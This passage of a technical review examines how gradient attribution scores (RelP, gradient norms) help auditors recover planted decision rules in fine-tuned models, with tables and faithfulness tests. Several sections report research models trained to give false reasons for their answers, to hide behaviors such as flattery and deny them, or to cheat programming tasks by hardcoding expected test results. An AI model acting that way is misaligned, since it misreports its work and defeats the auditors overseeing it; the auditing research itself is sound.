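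| Field | Gradient norm, unused | Gradient norm, used | AUC | RelP, unused | RelP, used | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 14.7 | 41.9 | 0.89 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 0.94 |
| Color | 8.4 | 25.8 | 0.93 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 0.98 |
| Drivetrain | 23.8 | 59.5 | 0.84 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 0.91 |
| Interior | 14.9 | 50.7 | 0.88 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 0.94 |
| Condition | 14.8 | 34.5 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 0.98 |
| Year | 29.6 | 71.9 | 0.79 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 0.81 |
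| Horsepower | 36.3 | 127.0 | 0.81 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 0.83 |
| MPG | 20.1 | 175.9 | 0.86 | 3.4 | 18.1 | 0.91 |
| Seats | 13.7 | 54.8 | 0.81 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 0.82 |
| Price | 45.6 | 211.0 | 0.82 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 0.86 |

The mean AUC is 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for gradient norms, while the logit lens and the SAE versions average 0.50 or 0.51. Every field scores higher on average when the rule uses it. Zhong and colleagues describe the increase as three- to fivefold for RelP, but in their averages it ranges from 1.6-fold for year to 5.6-fold for color.

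Both methods do worse on numeric fields than on two-valued ones. RelP averages 0.95 on the two-valued fields and 0.85 on the numeric ones, and gradient norms average 0.89 and 0.82. This may be because a car's value can fall on either side of a numeric threshold, close to it or far away, so the score can vary in more ways from row to row even when the rule always uses the field.

The differences are far too large to be noise, but the reported significance tests are probably too lenient. The rows are not independent, because each model contributes ten, and only about 20 of the 80 models use any given field. For example, the logit lens has an average AUC of exactly 0.50, yet six of its ten fields differ significantly from chance by these tests, three above and three below. Its AUC for color is 0.22, so the word "color" usually has a higher logit when the rule ignores color. Zhong and colleagues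 attribute this to a bias left over from Gemma's original training, but every model started from the same Gemma, so such a bias should be the same whether or not the rule uses color. Chance differences between a few dozen models seem a more likely explanation.

### Different fields in the same model

An auditor has one model and has to decide which of its fields matter, usually by sorting them by score. This is a different problem from the one the AUC measures. For the sorting to work, a color the model uses has to outscore a price it doesn't use, and with gradient norms it typically doesn't, as we saw earlier.

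We can make the same comparison for all 90 pairings of a used field with a different, unused field. With gradient norms, the unused field has the higher average in six of them. Price when unused averages higher than brand, color or condition when used, horsepower higher than color or condition, and year higher than color. With RelP, the used field always has the higher average, though the smallest margin is narrow. The highest average for an unused field is 7.3, for price, and the lowest for a used field is 7.7, for seats.

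Single rows can easily differ from their averages by more than that. In one published example, the rule is "yes if the car is used", and the car is a used BMW priced at $37,259. RelP gives condition 7.85 and price 6.82, which ranks them correctly, but the scores are too close to show that condition determines the answer and price has no effect on it. Dividing each score by the field's own average in models that ignore it separates them clearly, giving 3.1 for condition and 0.9 for price. But an auditor of a commercial model doesn't have a collection of similar models that are known to ignore price.

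The AUC can also make a method look worse than it is. For example, one model might respond steeply to every field, so that color scores 15 although the rule ignores it, and the field in the rule scores 45. In a second, flatter model, the rule uses color, which scores 12, and the other fields score 4. Comparing color's scores across the two models gives the wrong answer because 15 is more than 12, but ranking the fields within either model gives the right one. Some of the unexplained variance in gradient norms may come from such differences in overall steepness, which don't change the ranking within a model.

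A direct test would rank the fields within each row by score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) ranked tokens this way for text classifiers with a planted shortcut, a word or a few words that reveal the label. Its main measure was precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Zhong and colleagues don't report precision at k for fields, but it should be possible to compute it from their released evaluation data.

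Their published log for one depth-3 model, whose rule uses color, horsepower and drivetrain, shows the RelP scores of five cars. For four of them, those three fields have the three highest scores. For the fifth, a white car with 206 horsepower and all-wheel drive, price ranks third and color drops out of the top four, so 14 of the 15 top-three places are correct. The miss may not be an error, since color might not affect the answer for that car. Averaged over all ten cars in the log, the three fields score highest, with 14.2 for drivetrain, 12.4 for horsepower and 7.7 for color, followed by year with 6.3.

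### Why an unused price scores so high

The number of tokens is still the most obvious explanation. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many tokens each field has, so this remains an inference, but we can use digits as a rough substitute. Seats have one digit, mpg two, horsepower three, year four and price usually five. Dividing the unused gradient norms by these counts gives 13.7 for seats, 12.1 for horsepower, 10.1 for mpg, 9.1 for price and 7.4 for year. The division reduces the ratio of the highest to the lowest from 3.3 to 1.9 and moves price from first place to fourth. Token count could also explain why drivetrain has the highest unused score among the two-valued fields, if the tokenizer splits "FWD" and "AWD" into pieces.

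A field's position in the sentence could also affect its score. The test sentence always starts with the year and ends with the price, so the price is the last thing the model reads before the question. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, found that gradients can favor certain positions even when the input has no bearing on the label. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT to classify random sequences of 20 tokens, such as periods and commas. The labels were also random, so the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere. With ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favored the first position, while integrated gradients were more even across positions but preferred periods to commas. With BERT, the position bias across methods was mostly toward the end.

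These classifiers process text in both directions, while Gemma processes it from left to right, so the same biases may not appear in Pando. Position also can't be the whole explanation, because color comes second in the sentence, right after the year, and has the lowest unused score, while horsepower comes fourth and has the second highest.

A third possibility is that Gemma already associated price with buying, and that fine-tuning on a rule about mpg did not completely erase the association. Price could then move Δ a little without ever changing an answer. It would be irrelevant to the decision, as the resampling test indicates, and the gradient would also be correct, since it measures changes in Δ.

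These explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is position, an auditor could shuffle the order of the fields and average the scores. If it is token count, the auditor could average over tokens instead of summing, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does to turn token scores into sentence scores. But averaging has the drawback we saw earlier with fields whose influence comes from a single token. If price does influence Δ, the score needs no correction, and the auditor can find out whether that influence ever decides an answer only by changing the price.

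Longer rows would probably make the problem worse. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven attribution methods on prompts that hide a relevant piece of text among irrelevant material. All seven gave noticeable importance to the irrelevant text, and the errors grew with the length of the prompt. Pando's rows fit in one sentence and have ten fields, while a real loan file can have many more.

### Ten cars and a rule about mpg

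Averages over many models don't show how results vary from row to row. Zhong and colleagues published a log for a depth-1 model whose rule uses only mpg. It lists the model's answers for ten cars, six "no" and four "yes", and RelP scores for some of the cars. According to an appendix, these scores use the LN, Identity, Half and AH propagation rules, so the backward pass treats the attention weights as constant.

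From the ten answers, GPT-5.1 inferred the rule "yes if mpg ≤ 32", which correctly predicted 97% of the model's other answers. The actual threshold could be anywhere between 30 and 35 mpg, because the car with 30 mpg got a "yes" and the one with 35 got a "no". The middle of the mpg range is 35, and if the planted rule were "yes below 35", GPT-5.1's rule would be wrong only for cars with 33 or 34 mpg, about 4% of the total.

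| MPG | Answer | Score for mpg | Highest score for an unused field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | No | 43.1 | 17.0 (horsepower) |
| 55 | No | 29.6 | 11.1 (horsepower) |
| 58 | No | 29.6 | 12.9 (horsepower) |
| 30 | Yes | 2.5 | 6.5 (price) |
| 25 | Yes | 2.5 or less | 9.0 (price) |

On the "no" cars, mpg scores far higher than any other field. On the car with 30 mpg, it scores 2.5, behind price, horsepower and year, although mpg alone determined the answer. That is also below 3.4, the average score for mpg in models that ignore it. Depending on the exact threshold, between 26 and 30 of the 51 possible mpg values would turn this car's "yes" into a "no", so the resampling test would flip the answer more than half the time for mpg, but never for price.

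Saturation, as in the earlier threshold example, does not explain the scores at 30 and 58 mpg. It is consistent with the car with 35 mpg, which has the highest score and is probably right at the threshold. But in the earlier formula, the slope at 30 mpg is about 87,000 times the slope at 58, while in the log, the score at 58 mpg is about 12 times the score at 30.

The scores follow the answer, or the side of the threshold the mpg figure falls on, much more closely than the figure's distance from the threshold. One explanation is that the model answers "yes" by default and switches to "no" when mpg is high. Units that respond to high mpg would then be active for the cars with 35, 55 and 58 mpg and inactive for those with 25 and 30. RelP's Identity rule passes almost all the relevance through an active unit and hardly any through an inactive one, so a low mpg figure would receive little relevance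 for the "yes". Zhong and colleagues don't test this. Scoring a model with the reverse rule, "yes" for high mpg, would show whether the high scores go with high mpg or with the answer "no".

This log is probably more lopsided than most, because RelP reached an AUC of 0.91 for mpg. The AUC could be at most 0.75 if half the rows in every mpg model had scores typical of models that ignore mpg.

Averaged over the ten cars, mpg ranks first again, at 20.7, compared with 9.8 for horsepower, 7.0 for year and 6.4 for price. If the two "yes" cars missing from the table score about as low as the two in it, the six "no" cars account for roughly 95% of mpg's total. On the same assumption, two "no" cars out of ten would have been enough to put mpg first. Zhong and colleagues drew their cars from a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so a sample of ten would include fewer than two "no" cars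 only about 1% of the time. A sample of three would consist entirely of "yes" cars about one time in eight, and an auditor who examined only one car would pick a "yes" half the time.

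## Do the scores help an auditor predict the model's decisions?

An auditor can already study the model's past answers and ask for its reasons without white-box access. High scores for the right fields help only if they let the auditor predict the model's decisions more accurately than from those two sources alone.

A tool is easy to overrate when it is compared only with a weak alternative. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviors into 56 language models and had an AI agent look for them. One model had a bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, in 8 of 16 when it could also see the model's active features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool that sends the model many different prompts and supplies the first words of each reply.

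Looking inside a model may help an auditor only because nobody had questioned the model well enough. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed Pando to separate the benefit of looking inside from the effect of poor questioning.

### True, false and missing explanations

Pando controls what an auditor can learn by asking a model. Of the 720 models, 240 learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and another 240 learned to add a true reason that names the fields in the rule. The remaining 240 learned to give the correct answer with a false reason, taken from a second decision tree of the same depth that shares no fields with the real one. For example, a model that decides by condition might cite the price.

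The researchers ask for a reason by starting the model's reply with the answer it gave, adding "because", and letting the model write ten more tokens. Models trained on answers alone usually add nothing or something unrelated to the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the labeled rows an auditor has seen, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new row and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the highest accuracy any predictor could reach with the given information. Then

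0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If the model's stated reasons reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on the best prediction.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 60% chance of "yes". Guessing "yes" is then right 60% of the time. If W moves the probability to 30% or 90% with equal odds, the best guess is right 70% or 90% of the time, which averages 80%. The gain is 20 points. It cannot exceed the average shift in probability, which is 30 points here, and Pinsker's inequality limits that shift in terms of I. Here I is 0.205, measured with natural logarithms, so the bound allows a gain of up to 32 points.

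But information does not always improve accuracy. If W moved the probability of "yes" only to 55% or 65%, the best guess would be "yes" in both cases and accuracy would stay at 60%.

Zhong and colleagues conclude from the bound that any improvement must come from new information. This holds for a perfect predictor, but a tool can also help a real auditor by pointing to a pattern in the rows that the auditor missed.

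### Ten rows and one tool

The auditor in Pando consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen rows with the audited model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same rows, and writes a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 new rows. Accuracy is the share of those rows on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the audited model's.

The instructions are the same for every tool. For gradient norms and RelP, GPT-5.1 gets the score of each token, the total for each field and the average over the ten rows. It also gets a hint that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule.

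The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over car, movie and policy models, with 90% confidence intervals. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the model influence one another and the answer.

| Information given to GPT-5.1 | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows alone | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| Rows and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
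| Rows and gradient norms | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Rows and RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Rows and logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| Rows and circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |

Each column covers different models with newly drawn rules, so the fairest comparisons are within a column. Compared with rows alone, RelP adds 4.7 points when models give no explanations, 6.4 when they give true ones and 3.7 when they give false ones. Gradient norms add 2.9, 2.8 and 2.6 points, in the same order.

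Asking the model for explanations raises accuracy by 8.8 points when they are true, more than any white-box tool does, but lowers it by 1.9 points when they are false. When given false explanations, GPT-5.1 named fields from them 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% if its wrong guesses had been spread evenly. The drop in accuracy is probably small because the ten labeled rows often contradict the false reasons.

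The intervals for gradient norms and rows alone overlap in every column, and those for RelP and rows alone overlap in the last column. The overlap makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because all the methods used the same models and rows, and much of the spread comes from some rules being harder than others. That variation would cancel out in a direct comparison, but Zhong and colleagues do not give an interval for the difference.

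They also trained more car models on two other text formats, a fixed sentence and a list of keys and values. Across three formats and three kinds of explanation, both gradient methods beat rows alone in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 6.3 points for gradient norms and 1.1 to 6.3 for RelP. But RelP beat gradient norms in only five of the nine. In the key-value format without explanations, for example, gradient norms reached 77.9% and RelP 76.8%. The benefit of gradient-based scores is therefore more certain than the advantage of RelP over the simpler gradient norm.

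In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 received either the model's reasons or a tool's output, never both. The results show that asking an honest model for its reasons works better than RelP, but not whether RelP's output would help an auditor who already has those reasons.

### Why finding the fields is not enough

The scores improve GPT-5.1's choice of fields much more than its predictions. Zhong and colleagues measure the choice of fields with F1, which combines precision, the share of named fields that belong to the rule, with recall, the share of the rule's fields that GPT-5.1 names. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The results for models without explanations are, in percent:

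| Tree depth | Accuracy, rows alone | Accuracy, RelP | Field F1, rows alone | Field F1, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 |
| Average | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 61.6 ± 3.9 | 78.4 ± 2.7 |

On average, RelP raises F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. At depth 4, it raises F1 by 22.7 points and accuracy by 3.6, and random guessing would be right about half the time. Gradient norms have an average F1 of 73.6%.

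At depth 1, better scores could improve the auditor's accuracy only slightly. A two-valued field unrelated to the rule matches all ten answers, in one direction or the other, only about 0.2% of the time, so an auditor can usually identify the right field from the rows alone. If the field is numeric, the threshold could still lie anywhere between the nearest "yes" and the nearest "no". Guessing the middle of that gap misclassifies about 4.5% of new rows on average. Since half the fields are numeric, an auditor who knew the right field for certain would be about 98% accurate, only slightly better than GPT-5.1 with RelP.

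At depth 4, the auditor has too few labeled rows to cover the tree's 16 endpoints. Ten random rows reach only seven or eight of them on average. Someone who knew all four fields and every threshold, but had to guess the answer at each endpoint without a labeled row, would be right about 74% of the time. At depth 3, the figure would be about 87%. Scores that identify the fields perfectly still leave the thresholds and the answers at the endpoints unknown.

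The depth-3 log discussed earlier illustrates this. The three fields in the rule, color, horsepower and drivetrain, had the highest average RelP scores, but GPT-5.1 concluded that the model's answer is "yes" exactly when a car is white and has front-wheel drive. Both of these fields are correct but horsepower is missing, so precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%. GPT-5.1's rule predicted 75% of the new rows correctly, as expected if it were wrong at two of the eight endpoints.

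The prompt gave GPT-5.1 further evidence about horsepower by listing "at least 438 horsepower" as a rule that fit eight of the ten rows. But the prompt also included an instruction to start simple, and Zhong and colleagues think GPT-5.1 stopped because two fields already explained most of the rows. To include horsepower, GPT-5.1 would have had to work out which combinations of color and drivetrain horsepower matters for, and at what value.

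Scores help most when labeled rows are scarce. With three rows, RelP beats rows alone by about 10 points, both for models without explanations and for those with false ones. Three rows leave many irrelevant fields as candidates. An irrelevant two-valued field matches all three answers a quarter of the time. If the answers split two to one, an irrelevant numeric field with a freely chosen threshold matches them two thirds of the time. RelP can distinguish between such candidates because it gives ten scores per row, while the answer is a single "yes" or "no". The lead shrinks as the number of rows grows to 50.

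### Rules that are simpler than they look

Tree depth is a poor guide to how complicated a rule is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked the rules of 80 Pando car models and found that a single field reproduced the answers exactly for ten of the 20 depth-2 models and two of the 20 depth-3 models.

The way Pando generates its trees explains this. Its rules must be balanced, so a depth-2 tree has two "yes" and two "no" endpoints, which can be arranged in six ways. If both branches split the second field at the same value, four of the six arrangements make one field irrelevant. In the other two, the answer depends on whether the two conditions agree, as in "yes if the car is both used and white, or neither".

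In a rule of the second kind, neither field predicts the answer by itself, so an auditor learns little from ten rows without knowing which two fields to combine. Gradient scores probably help most with these rules, but neither group reports results for them separately. Wang and colleagues do report the rank correlation between a tool's accuracy and the accuracy of the best single-field rule. Among models of the same depth, it is 0.76 for rows alone, 0.61 for gradient norms and 0.59 for RelP. The two gradient methods depend less on the rule being simple than the other methods that use GPT-5.1 do.

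### A search that never opens the model

GPT-5.1 does not extract all the information it could from the ten labeled rows. Zhong and colleagues compared it with a program that draws 200,000 random decision trees of depth 1 to 4, discards any that do not match every labeled row, and predicts each new row by a vote of the remaining trees. The program does not use the model's internals or explanations.

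| Method | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, rows alone | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Tree search, rows alone | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.1, gradient norms | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.1, RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Tree search does about as well as GPT-5.1 with gradient norms. RelP leads tree search by 2.6 and 3.1 points in the first two columns, but by only 0.2 points when explanations are false. Some of the gain from gradient scores may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 find patterns already in the rows.

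Tree search has an advantage in this comparison because the program is given the rule's form, a decision tree of depth 4 or less. An auditor of a commercial loan model would not know the form, and searching the wrong kind of rule could work much worse. RelP is still better at finding the fields, with an F1 of 78.4% against 68.0% for models without explanations. A natural next step would be a tree search that prioritizes fields with high RelP scores.

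### An automated search for a better method

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try to improve on these results. It began with a method that combined gradient norms with the model's stated reasons, and tested 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600. During development it used only car models without explanations.

| Models | Accuracy, RelP | Accuracy, best variant | Field F1, RelP | Field F1, best variant |
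|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanations | 80.7 ± 3.7 | 82.7 ± 3.3 | 80.1 ± 4.7 | 85.0 ± 3.4 |
| Movies and policy, no explanations | 79.2 ± 2.5 | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 77.5 ± 3.4 | 80.5 ± 3.1 |
| All three, false explanations | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 79.5 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 77.5 ± 2.9 |

The gains are small and the intervals overlap. The agent switched from gradient norms to RelP within minutes. Most later improvements came from changing how it presented the information to GPT-5.1, for example by listing simple rules that fit the rows or by asking GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every row. The agent discarded more than 45 other attempts, including some with sparse autoencoders and attention weights.

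Random variation made progress hard to measure. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so the agent switched to a set of 40 models.

An auditor should be careful about copying how the best variant asks the model for its reasons. If one field's RelP score is more than 1.5 times as high as the next, the method inserts that field's name into the question. The model then completes a phrase such as "no, because the mpg" with "is 35". The prompt to GPT-5.1 describes the result as the model's self-reported reasoning, but RelP chose the field, so the statement adds little evidence beyond the RelP score. In the mpg model discussed earlier, this method even produced "yes, because the price is $61,135" for a car whose price had no effect on the answer.

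The coding agent also proposed changing field values to see how the model responded, which is the idea behind the resampling test. The researchers ruled this out because every method had to work with the same unmodified rows. This makes the comparison fair, but a real auditor with access to gradients can usually run new rows too. For the mpg model, three well-chosen questions would be enough to find the threshold. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the auditor choose its own rows.

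### Does the result depend on how the models were trained?

Zhong and colleagues caution that success on Pando may not carry over to harder tasks. They used one small model, synthetic rules and a light form of fine-tuning. Every rule also refers to fields named in the text. Each field has its own tokens, so adding up token scores gives a score for each input the rule uses. A loan model might respond to a ratio between two fields, or to the tone of an applicant's letter, and no single field score would capture that.

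They place more weight on the failures, arguing that a tool that doesn't help in such a favorable setting is unlikely to help in a real audit. But the setting may have been unfavorable to some tools. Wang and colleagues found that training on bare answers had damaged the 80 car models in other ways. Their chat quality fell to 86% of the original Gemma's, and a language model comparing solutions to school math problems could tell the car models' answers from Gemma's about 77% of the time.

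Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models on the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of imitating the correct one. The new models met the same 95% accuracy standard, and their chat quality rose to 94% of Gemma's. The math comparison was right only 55% of the time, close to chance.

They then reran nine methods and tested whether a method's accuracy changed more on models that had recovered more. They used four measures of recovery: general knowledge, chat quality, and the naturalness of the model's reasoning and of its activations. Beyond the effect of tree depth, the four measures together explained 25% of the variance in the logit lens's change in accuracy (p = 0.0002). Its accuracy improved most on models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. In one depth-3 model whose rule relies heavily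 on brand, retraining raised the logit lens's accuracy from 56% to 76%, because "BMW" now appeared near the top of its readouts for the BMWs that the model rejected.

For gradient norms, the four measures explained 1% of the variance (p = 0.907), so there is no sign that their usefulness depends on this kind of damage. For RelP, they explained 14% (p = 0.024), but this is not significant after correcting for the nine methods tested. If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution, because RelP's accuracy tended to worsen on models whose chat quality recovered most. These regressions compare models, so they do not show whether retraining raised or lowered a method's average accuracy.

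The same concern applies to other planted behaviors. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily white-box tools uncover a planted behavior depends strongly on the training objective, the behavior, the model's architecture and the training data. Even among models that showed the behavior equally strongly, there were large differences in how easily the tools uncovered it. More realistic training often made the behavior harder to find.

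### From evidence to a conclusion

An auditor can reach the wrong conclusion even with the right evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP procedure five times on each of two models. On a depth-1 model, GPT-5.1 found the correct rule every time. On a depth-3 model whose rule uses mpg, interior and horsepower, GPT-5.1's five rules had accuracies of 76%, 87%, 47%, 57% and 77%. None of them included horsepower, and three included price, which the real rule doesn't use. An auditor who ran the procedure only once could have ended up with a fairly good rule or one no better than chance.

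Sheshadri and colleagues call a related problem the tool-to-agent gap. They tested versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, which were further trained not to admit these behaviors when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box tool that generates many text openings for the model to continue.

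The five white-box tools, which did not include gradient attribution, helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had received the stronger version of that training.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for why useful evidence often fails to help. The first is that agents underuse their tools. The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The second is that noisy tools mislead agents. One tool alters the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The third is that agents struggle to turn evidence into the right hypothesis.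 In a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Pando largely avoids the first problem by giving GPT-5.1 the tool's output for every row. The second and third remain. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes built rules around price or left out horsepower despite its high score. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same scores, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

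Planted rules and behaviors may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviors from models responding to mostly real user prompts, then asked an AI predictor whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. In one case, Gemma misread a function in a program because its parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them nearly eliminated the error.

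None of the three tools Karvonen and colleagues tested, including sparse autoencoders, made the predictor more accurate than it was when reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Gradient attribution is designed to estimate that link, but they did not test it.

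## How are attributions tested when the true rule is unknown?

A commercial loan model has no planted rule to check attributions against, so they need indirect tests. These tests change the text, the training data or the model, then measure whether the output or the attribution scores respond as expected. Researchers developed most of these tests for images and film reviews, and applying them to table rows raises some additional problems.

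### Deleting the highest-scoring text

The most common test removes the fields or tokens with the highest scores and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Let s be the probability of the model's original answer, x the full row and R its highest-scoring part. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's answer depended on the highlighted tokens. Low sufficiency is also good because it means those tokens alone nearly reproduce the original answer. Researchers choose the size of R. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) repeats both measurements with the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

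The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives the used Toyota with 35 mpg a 90% chance of "yes". The chance is 60% if the model sees the condition, the mpg figure or both, and adding the price raises it by 30 points. With the price alone, the chance is 10%.

| Highlighted field | "Yes" with only this field | Sufficiency (lower is better) | "Yes" without this field | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
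|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Price | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Condition is the better explanation by sufficiency, and price by comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible, and that a third measure, infidelity, can conflict with both. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the output change predicted by the scores and the actual change when the input is perturbed. The gradient has low infidelity almost by definition when the perturbations are tiny, but that is little evidence of how well it predicts the effect of replacing one price with another. Shanklin and colleagues argue that developers have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

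A more basic problem is that a text with pieces missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much this matters for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each text and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then did the same with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-scoring set beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

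Changing the type of edit could reverse a test's result. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while gradient scores had about 83% with both. Switching the edit moved five of the 28 comparisons for attention weights across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long reviews.

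In the deletion tests, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. The gradient often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the adjectives that expressed the opinion. Such failures are easy to miss without random sets for comparison, because deleting almost any text lowers a model's confidence.

### Deleting an income or replacing it

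A loan application shows what goes wrong. The applicant and both models here are invented:

> Age: 41 / Job: Nurse / Income: 63,000 / Debt: 8,000 / Loan: 12,000. Approve (yes/no):

Model A uses the income. Model B doesn't use the amount but tends to reject any row with a missing field, because it was trained only on complete rows. The table gives Δ for each version of the row.

| Income in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
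|---|---|---|
| 63,000 (original) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Deleted | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 58,000, from another applicant | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 47,000, from another applicant | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 31,000, from another applicant | −1.5 | 2.0 |

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, deleting the income lowers the probability of approval from 88% to 27% in both models. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.61 for both, although model B would approve this applicant at any income. Replacing the income with other values distinguishes the two models, but one replacement is not enough, because an auditor who happened to draw 58,000 would conclude that model A hardly uses income either.

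Deleting a random field as a control would also expose model B, because losing the age or the job would lower its Δ just as much. Deleting single tokens can leave a malformed value. If "63" is the highest-scoring token, removing it leaves "Income: ,000". TabSHAP, a method for explaining language models' decisions on tables, avoids this by masking whole fields.

One version of the resampling test replaces an applicant's income with another applicant's, drawing the value from the table instead of a fixed range. The resulting row is complete and contains an income that somebody has, but the combination of values may still be unlikely.

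Developers can also train a model to handle missing text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model learns by filling in masked tokens, so an application with a masked field resembles its training inputs. Masking the income then shows how the model decides without it. This is useful if some applications are incomplete, but it does not show what the model would do with a lower income.

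### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Soft deletion scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and uses all of them instead of only a top group. Soft sufficiency keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, sets it to zero otherwise, and measures how much of the original output distribution remains. Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how much the output changes. Both are measured relative to the effect of setting every embedding to zero.

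Huang and Chan found that soft sufficiency favors methods that give high scores to many words. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores beat all six established methods. They kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose method A gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and method B gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the tokens identically, but A keeps 1.5 tokens on average and B only 1.07. B's scores are the squares of A's, so raising B's scores to the power 0.5 makes them equal to A's. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

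The paper also proposes a new attribution method, Grad-ELLM. In each chosen layer, it multiplies the information that attention copies from a token by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention output. It then adds up the products, sets negative totals to zero and combines the layers, so the result can't show that a field counted against the answer. The method explains the logit of one output word, so an auditor would have to adapt it to explain Δ.

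The comparison covered two sets of film reviews, true-or-false questions about a passage, and two text-generation tasks. Each cell gives the average corrected sufficiency followed by comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, because soft sufficiency measures how much of the model's original prediction remains.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.500 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.490 | 0.603 / 0.385 |
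| Gradient × input | 0.504 / 0.878 | 0.467 / 0.493 | 0.595 / 0.372 |
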